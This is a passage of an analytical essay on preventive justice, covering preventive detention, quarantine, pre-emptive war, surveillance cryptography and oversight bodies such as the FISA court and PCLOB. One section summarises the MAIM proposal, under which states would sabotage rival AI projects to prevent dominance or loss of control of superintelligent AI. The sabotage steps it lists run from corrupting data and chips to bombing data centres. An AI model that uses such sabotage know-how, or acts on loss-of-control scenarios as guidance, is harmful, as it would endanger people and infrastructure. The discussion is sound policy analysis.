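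Conspiracy law applies earlier, once people agree to commit a crime, but it doesn't cover someone who plans alone. Parliament has gone further for terrorism. Under a 2006 law, someone who buys a map to prepare for an attack can receive a life sentence.

People can be quarantined without intending any harm. *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health* distinguishes quarantine, which confines people who have been exposed to a disease and may turn out to be healthy, from isolation, which separates people known to be sick. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, the authorities in Sierra Leone quarantined an entire village. Quarantine can even endanger healthy people by keeping them close to infected ones.

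| Measure | What the state must show | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment for an attempt | An intention and an act beyond preparation | Usually after a fixed sentence |
| Punishment for conspiracy | An agreement to commit a crime, often with some step towards it | Usually after a fixed sentence |
| Quarantine | Possible exposure to a dangerous disease | When the incubation period is over |
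| Detention before trial | A criminal charge and a risk of flight or further crime | At the verdict, if not before |
| Preventive detention after a sentence | A past offence and a prediction of another, often with a mental disorder | When a court thinks the danger has passed, which may be never |

The US federal government and all 50 states have laws that allow preventive detention in various circumstances. Americans often suppose that their legal tradition forbids it, a belief that Klein and Wittes (2015) call a myth.

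Germany's history of preventive detention shows how widely such a power can spread. According to *Psychiatrists as forensic authorities*, it began with a Nazi law of November 1933 against "dangerous habitual offenders", a category that included thieves, gay men, beggars and vagrants. West Germany kept it after the war, and in the 1960s was still using it against people who had obtained loans by fraud. In 2011 the Constitutional Court ruled that the detention was too much like prison, and a reformed version took effect in 2013.

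### Dershowitz's case for open rules

Alan Dershowitz, a criminal defence lawyer who taught law at Harvard for 50 years, argues for a public legal framework for prevention in *Preemption* (2006) and *The Preventive State* (2025). In a shorter version of the argument, *The Preventative State* (Dershowitz, 2009), he points out that governments already act in advance through wiretaps, quarantines, targeted killings and wars. He thinks it is meaningless to be for or against prevention in general, and that the danger is that governments do so much of it without agreed rules.

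Dershowitz accepts more prevention than many civil libertarians do because he thinks deterrence works only if attackers fear punishment and society can survive the first attack. Both conditions might fail when a suicide terrorist has a weapon of mass destruction. Dershowitz still believes that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be convicted. But he doubts that it is also better for ten potential mass terrorists to go free than for one innocent suspect to spend a limited time in detention during an investigation.

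The factors he considers relevant include the quality of the information, the chance that intervening will fail, and whether each kind of harm can be undone. He also suggests a rough formula. Like the threshold rule explained earlier, it discounts the feared harm by the chance that it won't happen, then weighs the result against the harm of intervening.

Dershowitz recounts how American courts once applied a similar formula to dangerous speech. Judge Learned Hand had told courts to weigh the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the restriction on speech. In 1951 the Supreme Court used this test to uphold the convictions of Communist Party leaders, although their party had almost no chance of overthrowing the government. Under the test, a harm as grave as revolution can justify restricting speech even when it is extremely unlikely. In 1969 the Court began to require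 that the danger be both likely and imminent. This history is a good reason not to rely on Dershowitz's formula alone.

Federman, reviewing Dershowitz's 2025 book *The Preventive State*, reports that Dershowitz now proposes a sliding scale of acceptable error ratios for bail and sentencing. Dershowitz would tolerate ten acts of terrorism rather than authorise one act of torture, except where the result would be "mass casualties". That exception covers the cases in which a government would be most tempted to use torture. Federman also doubts that judges who balance risks according to their own experience will reach consistent decisions.

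Another review, Law & Liberty's *The Preventive State* (2025), argues that no single framework can cover every emergency and that "good faith and common sense usually suffice". The detention of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans after the attack on Pearl Harbor is a strong counterexample. It seemed like common sense to many officials at the time, but Dershowitz (2006), in *There may be trouble ahead*, calls it "immoral and foolish".

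That episode is also a problem for Dershowitz, because the courts did have a legal test. In 1944 the Supreme Court said it was applying "the most rigid scrutiny" and still upheld the order excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Government lawyers had withheld intelligence that contradicted the army's claims. A legal framework offers little protection if judges accept the government's account of the danger without seeing the evidence.

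### The case for strict limits

In *The Limits of the Preventive State*, Steiker (1998) complains that courts usually ask only whether a measure is really a punishment. If it isn't, they tend to assume it does little harm. One example is *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), in which the Supreme Court let Kansas confine Leroy Hendricks indefinitely after he had served his sentence for molesting children. The law applied to people whose "mental abnormality" or "personality disorder" made them likely to commit sexual violence.

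Hendricks had testified that he couldn't control his urges under stress. Steiker worries more about the wording, since almost anyone who commits an appalling crime could be called abnormal. Steiker thinks the state should indefinitely confine only people who are truly unable to understand or obey the law. It should leave everyone else free unless they commit a crime, and prosecute them if they do.

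Steiker also feared a "Big Brother" state that used new technology to learn ever more about its citizens. In the essay, Steiker called for limits but did not say what they should be. In a later chapter, *Proportionality as a Limit on Preventive Justice* (2013), Steiker examined one possible limit, the rule that a measure must be in proportion to the danger, and found it difficult to apply. One reason is that almost any measure can seem proportionate to a catastrophe, which was also a problem for Hand's formula.

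In *Preventive Justice* (2014), the Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner propose limits on preventive action by the state. According to Carvalho (2015), in *Book Review*, they accept that protecting people from harm has always been part of the state's job. But they fear that the state usually puts this ahead of its duty of justice, which requires it to respect each person's rights. They would have the state presume that people are harmless, detain them only as a last resort, review each detention regularly and hold detainees in conditions unlike those of a prison.

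Carvalho objects that Ashworth and Zedner take their principles from criminal law without asking enough about what is wrong with it. Ashworth, Zedner and Dershowitz all want public rules, which narrows their disagreement. Dershowitz would let the state detain more innocent people if the danger were grave enough, while Ashworth and Zedner are more concerned to keep individual rights from being outweighed.

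In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, Ferzan (2014) looks for a middle way by comparing prevention with self-defence. If a man points a gun at a woman and threatens to kill her, she may shoot him. He can't complain that he might have missed or changed his mind, because he gave up that complaint by choosing to threaten her. If she were instead trapped at the bottom of a well and an enemy pushed an innocent man in on top of her, she might be allowed to kill him to save herself, but he would have done nothing to lose his right to life.

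Ferzan argues that the state may restrain people who, like the gunman, intend a harm or are willing to risk one without justification, and who have acted on that intention or willingness. A court would have to find this proved, perhaps beyond reasonable doubt. An agency would then supervise the person to stop that particular crime, until the person gave up the plan.

This would rule out detaining someone merely because of a risk score. But a state with that much proof could often prosecute the person instead, at least in a country with broad laws against preparing for terrorism. Ferzan replies that such laws distort criminal law by punishing people for very early steps. Supervision would also be milder than prison, since it might involve only a curfew or a ban on meeting certain people.

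### Whether acting on a prediction denies someone a choice

Steiker's argument depends on the idea that people can choose. Someone who seems certain to commit a murder might still decide against it at the last moment, and detention takes away that chance. *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* lists a similar complaint, that preventive detention dehumanises people, among the main objections to it.

Predicting what someone will do doesn't in itself deny their free will. A bank can expect a customer to default without thinking he has no choice. The objection about free will is better understood as a claim that, because people can choose, the state owes them an opportunity to do the right thing. Giving someone that opportunity puts other people at risk. It seems right to accept that risk to avoid detaining a possible burglar, but much less so for someone who may destroy a city.

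Defenders of preventive detention point out that quarantine also confines people who have done nothing to deserve it. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?*, Douglas (2019) notes that the two have much in common, since an offender who has completed a sentence deserves no further confinement either. Critics of preventive detention who accept quarantine therefore have to explain how the two differ.

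The philosopher Derk Pereboom bases his theory of criminal justice on this comparison. He doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that would make them deserve punishment, but thinks society may still confine dangerous people for the same reason it may quarantine the sick. *Free will, quarantines, and moral enhancements* explains that the model allows only as much interference as the danger requires. According to *The Big Minority View*, the model does not justify making confinement miserable, even if it has to last for life. These limits are stricter than those in most prison systems. But Pereboom and his co-author Gregg Caruso accept that the model might, in extreme cases, permit detaining someone who has not yet committed a crime.

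Quarantine differs from preventive detention in at least three ways. First, as *Justifications for Non-Consensual Medical Intervention* points out, doctors may be able to predict infection more accurately than anyone can predict crime. Second, quarantine usually lasts days or weeks, after which a healthy person can go home, whereas no test can show that someone will never commit a crime. Third, a person has to decide to commit a crime, while a carrier can spread a virus without choosing to.

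The third difference is not absolute, because the danger a disease carrier poses can depend on what the carrier chooses to do, as it does with a would-be criminal. Mary Mallon, an Irish cook in New York, carried typhoid without being ill. The city confined her in 1907 and released her in 1910, after she promised to stop cooking. She went back to it under a false name, and in 1915 an outbreak at the maternity hospital where she worked infected about 25 people, two of whom died. The city then confined her until her death in 1938.

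Mallon's story supports both sides. Two people died because New York trusted her, but confining her for 23 years was not the only alternative. The city knew of hundreds of other healthy carriers and left most of them free. It could have paid her a pension or trained her for another job.

### From an imminent attack to a distant one

Similar questions arise when a state considers attacking another state first. The American Prospect (2003) observes that both criminal law and the law of war strongly disfavour purely preventive action, because detention and killing are the most extreme things a state can do. The law of war has no equivalent of a court that hears evidence beforehand, so the state that feels threatened usually decides for itself whether an attack is justified.

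The classic test for using force before a harm occurs comes from a raid in December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and set fire to the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. At least one American died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that the force must not be excessive. The raid itself might fail this test, since the ship was docked and Britain could have demanded that American officials stop it.

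In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that this standard was too strict. He would let a state strike first when it faces a "sufficient threat", meaning that an enemy clearly intends to injure it, the enemy's active preparations make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. An enemy's growing strength alone would not justify a strike.

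Walzer's main example was Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had expelled UN peacekeepers, closed a strait to Israeli ships and moved its army to the border. Dershowitz treats the attack as the clearest kind of pre-emption, against an enemy in the final stages of planning. Walzer thought Egypt's president would probably have been content to keep his gains without a war. He still considered the attack justified, because Israel had good reason to be afraid and could not keep its reservists mobilised indefinitely.

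The US *National Security Strategy* of September 2002 went much further. It argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might attack without any visible mobilisation, so the idea of imminent threat had to change. The United States would act even if "uncertainty remains as to the time and place" of an attack. The document called this pre-emption, but in the ethics of war it is preventive action. The British attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised his government in March 2003 that international law recognised a right to respond proportionately to an imminent attack, but not the broader right the strategy claimed.

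### The mistake about Iraq

The United States and its allies invaded Iraq that month, saying it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Their legal case relied mainly on earlier UN resolutions, but their public argument was largely about prevention. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

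This false positive had understandable causes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than American intelligence had believed, and analysts did not want to underestimate it again. Saddam Hussein also contributed to the mistake by leaving it unclear what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran.

Even accurate reports of Iraqi stockpiles would not have met Walzer's standard. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq was, for now, avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a reason for war. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding a stockpile. They wanted several more months, and their presence made it harder for Iraq to build weapons in the meantime. Walzer opposed the invasion for reasons like these. Dershowitz still listed the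 invasion among the "close calls" in 2006, after the search for stockpiles had failed.

More than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died violently in the years after the invasion. The legal scholars David Cole and Jules Lobel argue that the war also failed to stop other states from seeking nuclear weapons (book summarised in Kirkus Reviews, 2007). North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006. Libya did agree to give up its nuclear programme nine months after the invasion, and supporters of the war claimed this as a success, but secret talks had begun before the fighting.

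### Threatening sabotage to prevent AI dominance

Pre-emptive action can also be meant to stop someone from gaining too much power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world with AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their argument has four premises:

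1. A state that built AI far better than people at nearly everything would endanger its rivals' survival, whether it controlled the AI or lost control of it.
2. Rivals could discover such a project through espionage.
3. They could disable it more easily than its owner could protect it. Burying a large data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it.
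4. If every state knew this, none would make the attempt.

The threatened action would begin with spying and secret sabotage, such as corrupting data or making chips fail. If that didn't work, a state might openly attack the project's computers or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They recommend agreeing on these steps in advance, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections to reduce the danger.

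Acting against a rival for training a model would usually be preventive rather than pre-emptive, because the rival would not be preparing an attack. It would fail Webster's test and probably Walzer's, which requires an intention to injure. But Ferzan's account of self-defence also covers people who are willing to risk a harm without justification. A government that accepted a one in ten chance of losing control of an AI that could kill everyone would fit that description, even if it meant well.

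Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are poor evidence of how advanced a project is, because better methods can achieve more with less equipment, so a state might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a flaw in an iPhone or in office messaging software would let spies read what most AI developers tell one another. They also suggest that AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing secrets.

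Deciding where to draw the line is at least as hard. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. If this made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would take a year. But a company can automate its research one task at a time, so there may be no clear point at which people are no longer needed. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this line is too unclear, and that once a project crosses it, a rival may be too late to stop it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed perfectly clear lines. That is true of nuclear deterrence, but everyone can at least recognise a nuclear attack when it happens.

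In March 2025, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to strike first. A government that doesn't launch its missiles can be fairly sure of avoiding nuclear retaliation. Under MAIM, it would have to guess how much AI research its rivals would tolerate.

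History only partly supports the threat of sabotage that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but didn't do it. States have bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. The most likely targets of MAIM, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

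Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, but it is a poor deterrent if the victim never notices it. States that expect sabotage may also blame a rival for ordinary breakdowns. It may not gain much time either. The Stuxnet computer worm, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope it will push states towards agreements that each side can verify.

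If it worked, MAIM would limit states' power over one another, but not each government's power over its own people. Rival governments could all use AI to watch and control their citizens without threatening one another's survival. The proposal would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, leaving the greatest power with the few governments able to sabotage rivals' AI projects.

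### A grave threat that is unlikely and has no date

The conditions are hardest to apply when a possible catastrophe is improbable and nobody knows when it might happen. Suppose a government learns of a sect with 200 members, a few of them trained biologists, whose writings look forward to a plague. Analysts estimate a 1 per cent chance that the sect will release a deadly disease within the next 20 years. As far as anyone knows, no member has taken any step towards doing so.

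We can apply Dershowitz's formula to this case if we assume that each person killed would lose 40 years of life, and that a year in detention is as bad as losing a year of life. Detaining the whole sect for 20 years would then be as bad as losing 4,000 years of life. The table compares this with the years that detention could be expected to save, first if the government does nothing else, and then if laboratory controls would already stop nine attacks in ten.

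| Deaths in an attack | Years saved by detention alone | Extra years saved if controls are in place | Cost of detention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1 million | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

Milder measures make detention unjustified for the smaller attack, but the formula still favours detention for the larger one even with those measures in place. Without them, the formula would favour detention at any probability above one in 10,000, and analysts can't measure a risk that small for something that has never happened. The formula is also misleading when a government applies it repeatedly. If there were 1,000 such sects, the government would lock up 200,000 people, although about 990 of the sects would never have attacked anyone.

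Most of the other standards forbid detention here. Nobody has attempted a crime or agreed to one, and nobody has acted on a harmful intention, which Ferzan requires. Quarantine offers weak support for detention, because the attack has no known date and the confinement would have no natural end. Walzer's standard for states would also count against detention, because there is no active preparation and the government can investigate without greatly increasing the risk. Only the 2002 doctrine, which accepts uncertainty about when an attack will come, clearly supports detention.

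A better response would begin with reversible measures that don't depend on predicting what any particular person will do. The government could license and inspect every laboratory that handles dangerous germs, whoever owns it. Steiker describes how even inspections like these can become ordinary policing. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a police inspection of a junkyard that uncovered evidence of stolen cars, although the police hadn't suspected the owner of anything beforehand. The law should therefore specify what inspectors may look for and what they may do with anything else they find. If they discovered that a member of the sect was secretly growing a dangerous germ, the government would have grounds to arrest that person and search for accomplices.

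This approach would fail against a weapon that a member could make without a laboratory. A government that followed it might lose a million people because it had refused to detain 200. Anyone who supports the approach has to accept that possibility, which becomes harder to do as such weapons become easier to make.

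## Whether surveillance can be designed so that those who run it cannot abuse it

A law that limits what inspectors may look for achieves little if nobody can tell when they look for something else. Governments usually appoint overseers to check, but overseers need access to the same sensitive files and could misuse them too. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this the recursive oversight problem. They think cryptography can ease it by letting people search or check data they cannot read.

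Structured transparency aims to arrange an information system so that each party learns only what it legitimately needs and no single party can operate the system alone. The idea is older than computers. A secret ballot shows who won without showing how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can clear a bag of explosives without anyone seeing what is inside. Most surveillance reveals far more than it needs to. To find out whether a suspect was on a street, police watch a video of everyone who was there, and once they have a copy, no technical barrier stops them from using it for something else.

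### A search that gives only one answer

Suppose a country lets people buy up to 7 kilograms a year of a chemical that bomb-makers also want. One customer buys 3 kilograms from one supplier and 5 from another. Neither supplier can see that the customer has exceeded the limit, and the police would normally need everyone's sales records to find out. A system of the kind Trask and colleagues have in mind could detect the breach without showing anyone the records:

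1. Each supplier replaces customers' names with codes, splits each sales figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, and sends one number each to a court, a parliamentary committee and a privacy regulator.
2. The police ask whether anyone has exceeded the limit. The search runs only if all three bodies agree.
3. Each body adds up the numbers it holds for each customer.
4. The bodies combine their results, and the police receive only a yes or a no. If the answer is yes, they need a warrant to learn the customer's name.

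| | Court | Committee | Regulator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First supplier's sale | 41 | −60 | 22 | 3 |
| Second supplier's sale | −17 | 30 | −8 | 5 |
| Sum | 24 | −30 | 14 | 8 |

The court sees only 41 and −17, and can't work out from them what the customer bought. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, so that a single piece reveals nothing.) By exchanging more messages, the bodies can check whether the total is above 7 without learning that it is 8. Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. If one body refuses to take part, the other two can't do anything with their pieces. Designers can relax this rule, for instance by letting any four of five bodies run a search, so that no single body can block it.

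Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts:

| Part | In the chemical example | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The bodies process sales records they can't read | Multi-party computation, or homomorphic encryption, which calculates directly on encrypted data |
| Output privacy | The answer doesn't give away other customers' purchases | Differential privacy, which adds random noise to results |
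| Input verification | The records really came from the suppliers | Digital signatures, or zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a fact without revealing the data behind it |
| Output verification | The bodies ran the approved search and no other | Proofs that a computer followed the agreed steps |
| Flow governance | Nobody can run or change the search alone | Splitting control among several bodies |

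Some of these methods are in everyday use. Digital signatures protect online payments, and since 2024 iPhones have used homomorphic encryption to look up possible spam callers without revealing the number to the company that keeps the list. In 2015 Estonian researchers used multi-party computation to link about 10 million tax records with 600,000 education records. But homomorphic encryption requires a lot of computing, and multi-party computation requires a lot of communication. Trask and colleagues complained in 2020 that the field lacked general-purpose software, and Bluemke, Collins and colleagues made the same complaint in 2023 in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

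In 2026 a yearly search of chemical sales is easily feasible, but running an AI model on encrypted live video of everyone in the world is not. The wearable monitors that Bostrom imagines would therefore have to analyse unencrypted footage, even if only inside the device.

Differential privacy is mature enough that the US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, but a search that uses it can't reliably find a lone attacker. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by at most a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 2.7, a common choice, and a search answers "yes" 1 per cent of the time when there is no attacker. It can answer "yes" at most 2.7 per cent of the time when there is one.

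### What cryptography cannot guarantee

Restricting the police to yes-or-no answers doesn't protect people if the police can ask as many questions as they like. Each answer can halve the number of people who match all the answers so far, so 33 well-chosen questions can single out one person among 8 billion. The approving bodies therefore have to limit the number of questions and understand what each one is for.

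Cryptography also cannot guarantee that the records are true. A signature proves that a supplier sent a record, but the customer may have used a forged identity card, or an official may have persuaded the supplier to invent a purchase. And if all three approving bodies secretly pooled their pieces, they could read everything, and outsiders might never know.

Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the search itself can be wrong. China's authorities, for example, could have searched encrypted data for people who studied the Quran, with every required approval. In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to compare photos uploaded to its cloud service with a list of known images of child abuse. Encryption would have stopped Apple from seeing any matches until an account had about 30. More than 90 civil-liberties groups objected, partly because governments could press Apple to add other images to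 the list, and Apple dropped the plan in December 2022. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that people can use these tools for bad ends, and say that anyone who describes a flow of information as ideal should specify for whom.

Finally, a parliament that requires three approvals can later require one, or order suppliers to send readable records straight to the police. Companies that offer encryption must obey such laws or leave the market. In February 2025, after a reported secret order from the British government, Apple stopped offering new customers in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud storage.

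### Guaranteed benefits and citizen panels

Nielsen, the physicist who discussed the vulnerable world hypothesis, asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance", using "provably" to mean mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards where it isn't. He offers it as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thinks would protect people only if well-meaning developers built all the AI.

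Nielsen is struck by how little harm Apple seems to have done him, although it knows more about him than the Stasi knew about most East Germans. He notes that surveillance systems have usually had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. He finds these gaps encouraging because they mean many obvious improvements remain untried.

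But Nielsen leaves the design for later work, and his examples offer little guidance. One is Apple, but Apple can't imprison its customers, and they can buy another phone. Another is Signal, a messaging service that puts its users' interests first, but it does so largely by collecting almost nothing about them. A system that has to detect someone building a weapon can't do that. He argues that surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computing is, which might make it easier to control AI, but a monopoly is also what critics of surveillance fear.

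Bostrom proposes citizen panels that would forward a clip for investigation only if at least 10 of 100 viewers voted to do so. This would stop an officer with a grudge from forwarding a clip alone. If each viewer has a 5 per cent chance of finding a harmless clip suspicious, the panel will forward about 3 per cent of harmless clips. But if 15 per cent of citizens are suspicious of the way some minority prays, the panel will forward about 94 per cent of clips showing those prayers. Requiring 50 votes would solve that problem, but the panel would then miss dangers that only a few viewers know enough to recognise, such as unusual laboratory work.

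If the software flagged one wearer in 1,000 at any moment, as in the earlier estimate of staffing costs, the panels would also need 800 million people, a tenth of humanity, to view the 8 million clips. The software would have to flag perhaps a thousandth as many people for the scheme to be practical. Even then, the panels would protect nobody if the authorities could get the same footage another way.

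### Letting citizens watch the state

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer and physicist David Brin argued that people stay free when everyone, including the powerful, can see what everyone else is doing and hold them to account. He preferred exposing the state to public view over hiding citizens from it.

Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, objects that equal visibility doesn't help when power is unequal. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you gain nothing comparable by seeing the officer's. Schneier suggests thinking of power as an exponent on information. If, for illustration, a citizen's exponent is 1 and the state's is 2, doubling what each knows about the other doubles the value of that information to the citizen but quadruples it for the state. A fair exchange of information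 can therefore widen the gap between them.

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* that secrecy also benefits the powerful most. He thinks citizens can increase their own power by pooling their influence in campaign groups, and he asks for a single case in history in which elites let anyone stop them from watching others. If there is none, he argues, privacy laws won't stop officials from looking, and people's best protection is to catch them looking. He compares this to a restaurant, where diners rarely stare because others would notice. Paper screens between the tables would seem more private, but people could peep through the gaps unseen.

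Schneier and Brin disagree less than this suggests, because Schneier also wants cameras pointed at the police. He describes Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old arrested over a shooting in New York, who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that he questioned Crespo. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years in prison instead of 15 and charged the detective with perjury.

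The recording helped Crespo because a court could act on it. Depositors in Henan also noticed that their health codes were being misused, but whether anyone was punished depended on the Communist Party. Brin's approach works only if independent courts or voters can act on what citizens see. It also suits everyday policing better than a search for secret weapons, because publishing each search as it happened would show attackers what to avoid.

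### Courts that hear only one side

An official who needs a warrant must persuade a judge before searching. In national security cases, the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears these requests, usually in secret and with only the government's lawyers present. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications. This is weak evidence for critics' claim that the court is a rubber stamp, since lawyers may submit only requests they expect to win. American judges also refused only one ordinary criminal wiretap in 2013, while authorising more than 3,500. Judge Reggie Walton, who then presided over the surveillance court, reported that over three months of that year its questions had led to substantial changes in 24 per cent of cases.

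A more serious weakness is that the court depends on what the government tells it, so false inputs are as much a problem for a judge as for an encrypted database. In 2009 the court learned that the NSA had been checking new phone records against a list of about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the court's standard for suspicion. The agency had misdescribed the list to the judges for more than two years. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer admitted altering an email used in preparing one of them.

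Section 702 covers surveillance of foreigners abroad. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the court approves annual certifications that set the scope of collection, rather than approving individual targets. A certification remains in force even if the law lapses, so collection continued after Section 702 lapsed in June. In November, intelligence chiefs asked Congress to restore the law, and legislators are still arguing about whether agencies should need a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages.

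### A watchdog that the president can dismiss

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which judged the NSA's phone-records programme illegal in 2014, can read classified files but can't order an agency to do anything. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum, which it has lost before. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) describes members hurrying to finish classified reports before one such loss.

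On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed two of the board's Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days. They didn't resign, and Trump fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). A third Democrat also left, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican.

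LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton ruled the firings illegal. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that an unlimited power to dismiss members would make them "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. In July an appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), put his order on hold, and it then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026, and Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* summarises the decision as giving presidents unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies. LeBlanc and Felten's case was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with them.

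Meanwhile, the board's staff produced a report on Section 702 in April 2026, under rules for operating without a quorum that the full board had adopted in 2024. According to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), the report praised the surveillance and raised concerns that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely to spot threats. By contrast, the board's Democratic majority had recommended in 2023 that agencies get a court's approval before reviewing Americans' messages, according to the journalist Eric Tucker.

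Civil-liberties groups dismissed the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's new report on section 702 of FISA as the work of one member. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, says it makes a strong case for renewing the law. The report may well be right. The board found that agencies followed the rules for choosing targets more than 99.8 per cent of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). But that figure doesn't cover the FBI's searches for information about Americans. The public can't inspect the classified evidence and has to trust the board, which is harder when the president has fired members who might have disagreed.

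The Netherlands gives its overseers a veto. Since 2018 a committee of three, at least two of them former judges, has reviewed ministers' permission for methods such as hacking and phone tapping before the intelligence agencies use them. If the committee finds the permission unlawful, the operation can't go ahead. The agencies complained that this was too slow, and parliament passed a temporary law, in force since July 2024, that replaced some of these advance checks with supervision during operations against foreign hackers. The committee's technical expert, Bert Hubert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. The law partly made up for the change by giving the body that supervises operations the power to stop them, but it shows that parliament can weaken a veto it has granted.

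### Using AI to audit the watchers

An AI auditor could read every search that officials make, compare it with the reason they gave and flag those that don't fit. People can do this for the 7,413 searches for Americans that the FBI made in Section 702 data in 2025, about 20 a day, but they could hardly do it for millions a year. False alarms also matter less here than in a search for terrorists, because each one takes some of a reviewer's time but doesn't send anyone to prison.

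Cryptography could keep the auditor from becoming another powerful insider. Bluemke and colleagues explain that it could let an auditor run particular tests, such as looking for signs of fraud, and learn only the results. It could also prove that the model in use is the version outsiders approved. But somebody still has to choose that version, write its instructions and act on its reports.

If an agency's director does all this, AI auditing mainly strengthens the director. It would catch a clerk who looks up a former girlfriend, but it might also catch a whistleblower who copies evidence of the director's crimes. The public learned of the FBI's campaign against dissent from stolen files and of the NSA's phone-records programme from a leak, and good AI auditing might have prevented both disclosures.

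AI auditing adds a real check on abuse if people with different interests control the auditors. A court, the opposition party and a privacy regulator could each run their own auditor on the same encrypted log of searches. They should also use different models, because copies of one model would tend to miss the same abuses. Even then, an auditor can only report what is in the log, so it would miss searches that a government ran on a second, unrecorded system.

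### Corrupt insiders and captured systems

Design safeguards work best against individuals who break the rules. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse in about ten years, many involving staff who had spied on partners or acquaintances. Some were discovered only because the culprit confessed. If every search had required approval from two other institutions, the staff responsible would have needed accomplices.

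The FBI's experience shows that even a small change can have a large effect. The bureau has admitted improperly searching Section 702 data for people involved in the 2021 Capitol riot and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. It later changed its software so that agents had to opt in to searching this data, and required lawyers to approve large batches of searches. According to official figures, searches for Americans fell from nearly 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 119,000 in the next. One investigation of a cyber-attack accounted for well over a million of the earlier searches, but the fall is large even without them. Nextgov reports a further drop to about 57,000 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, before the small rise in 2025.

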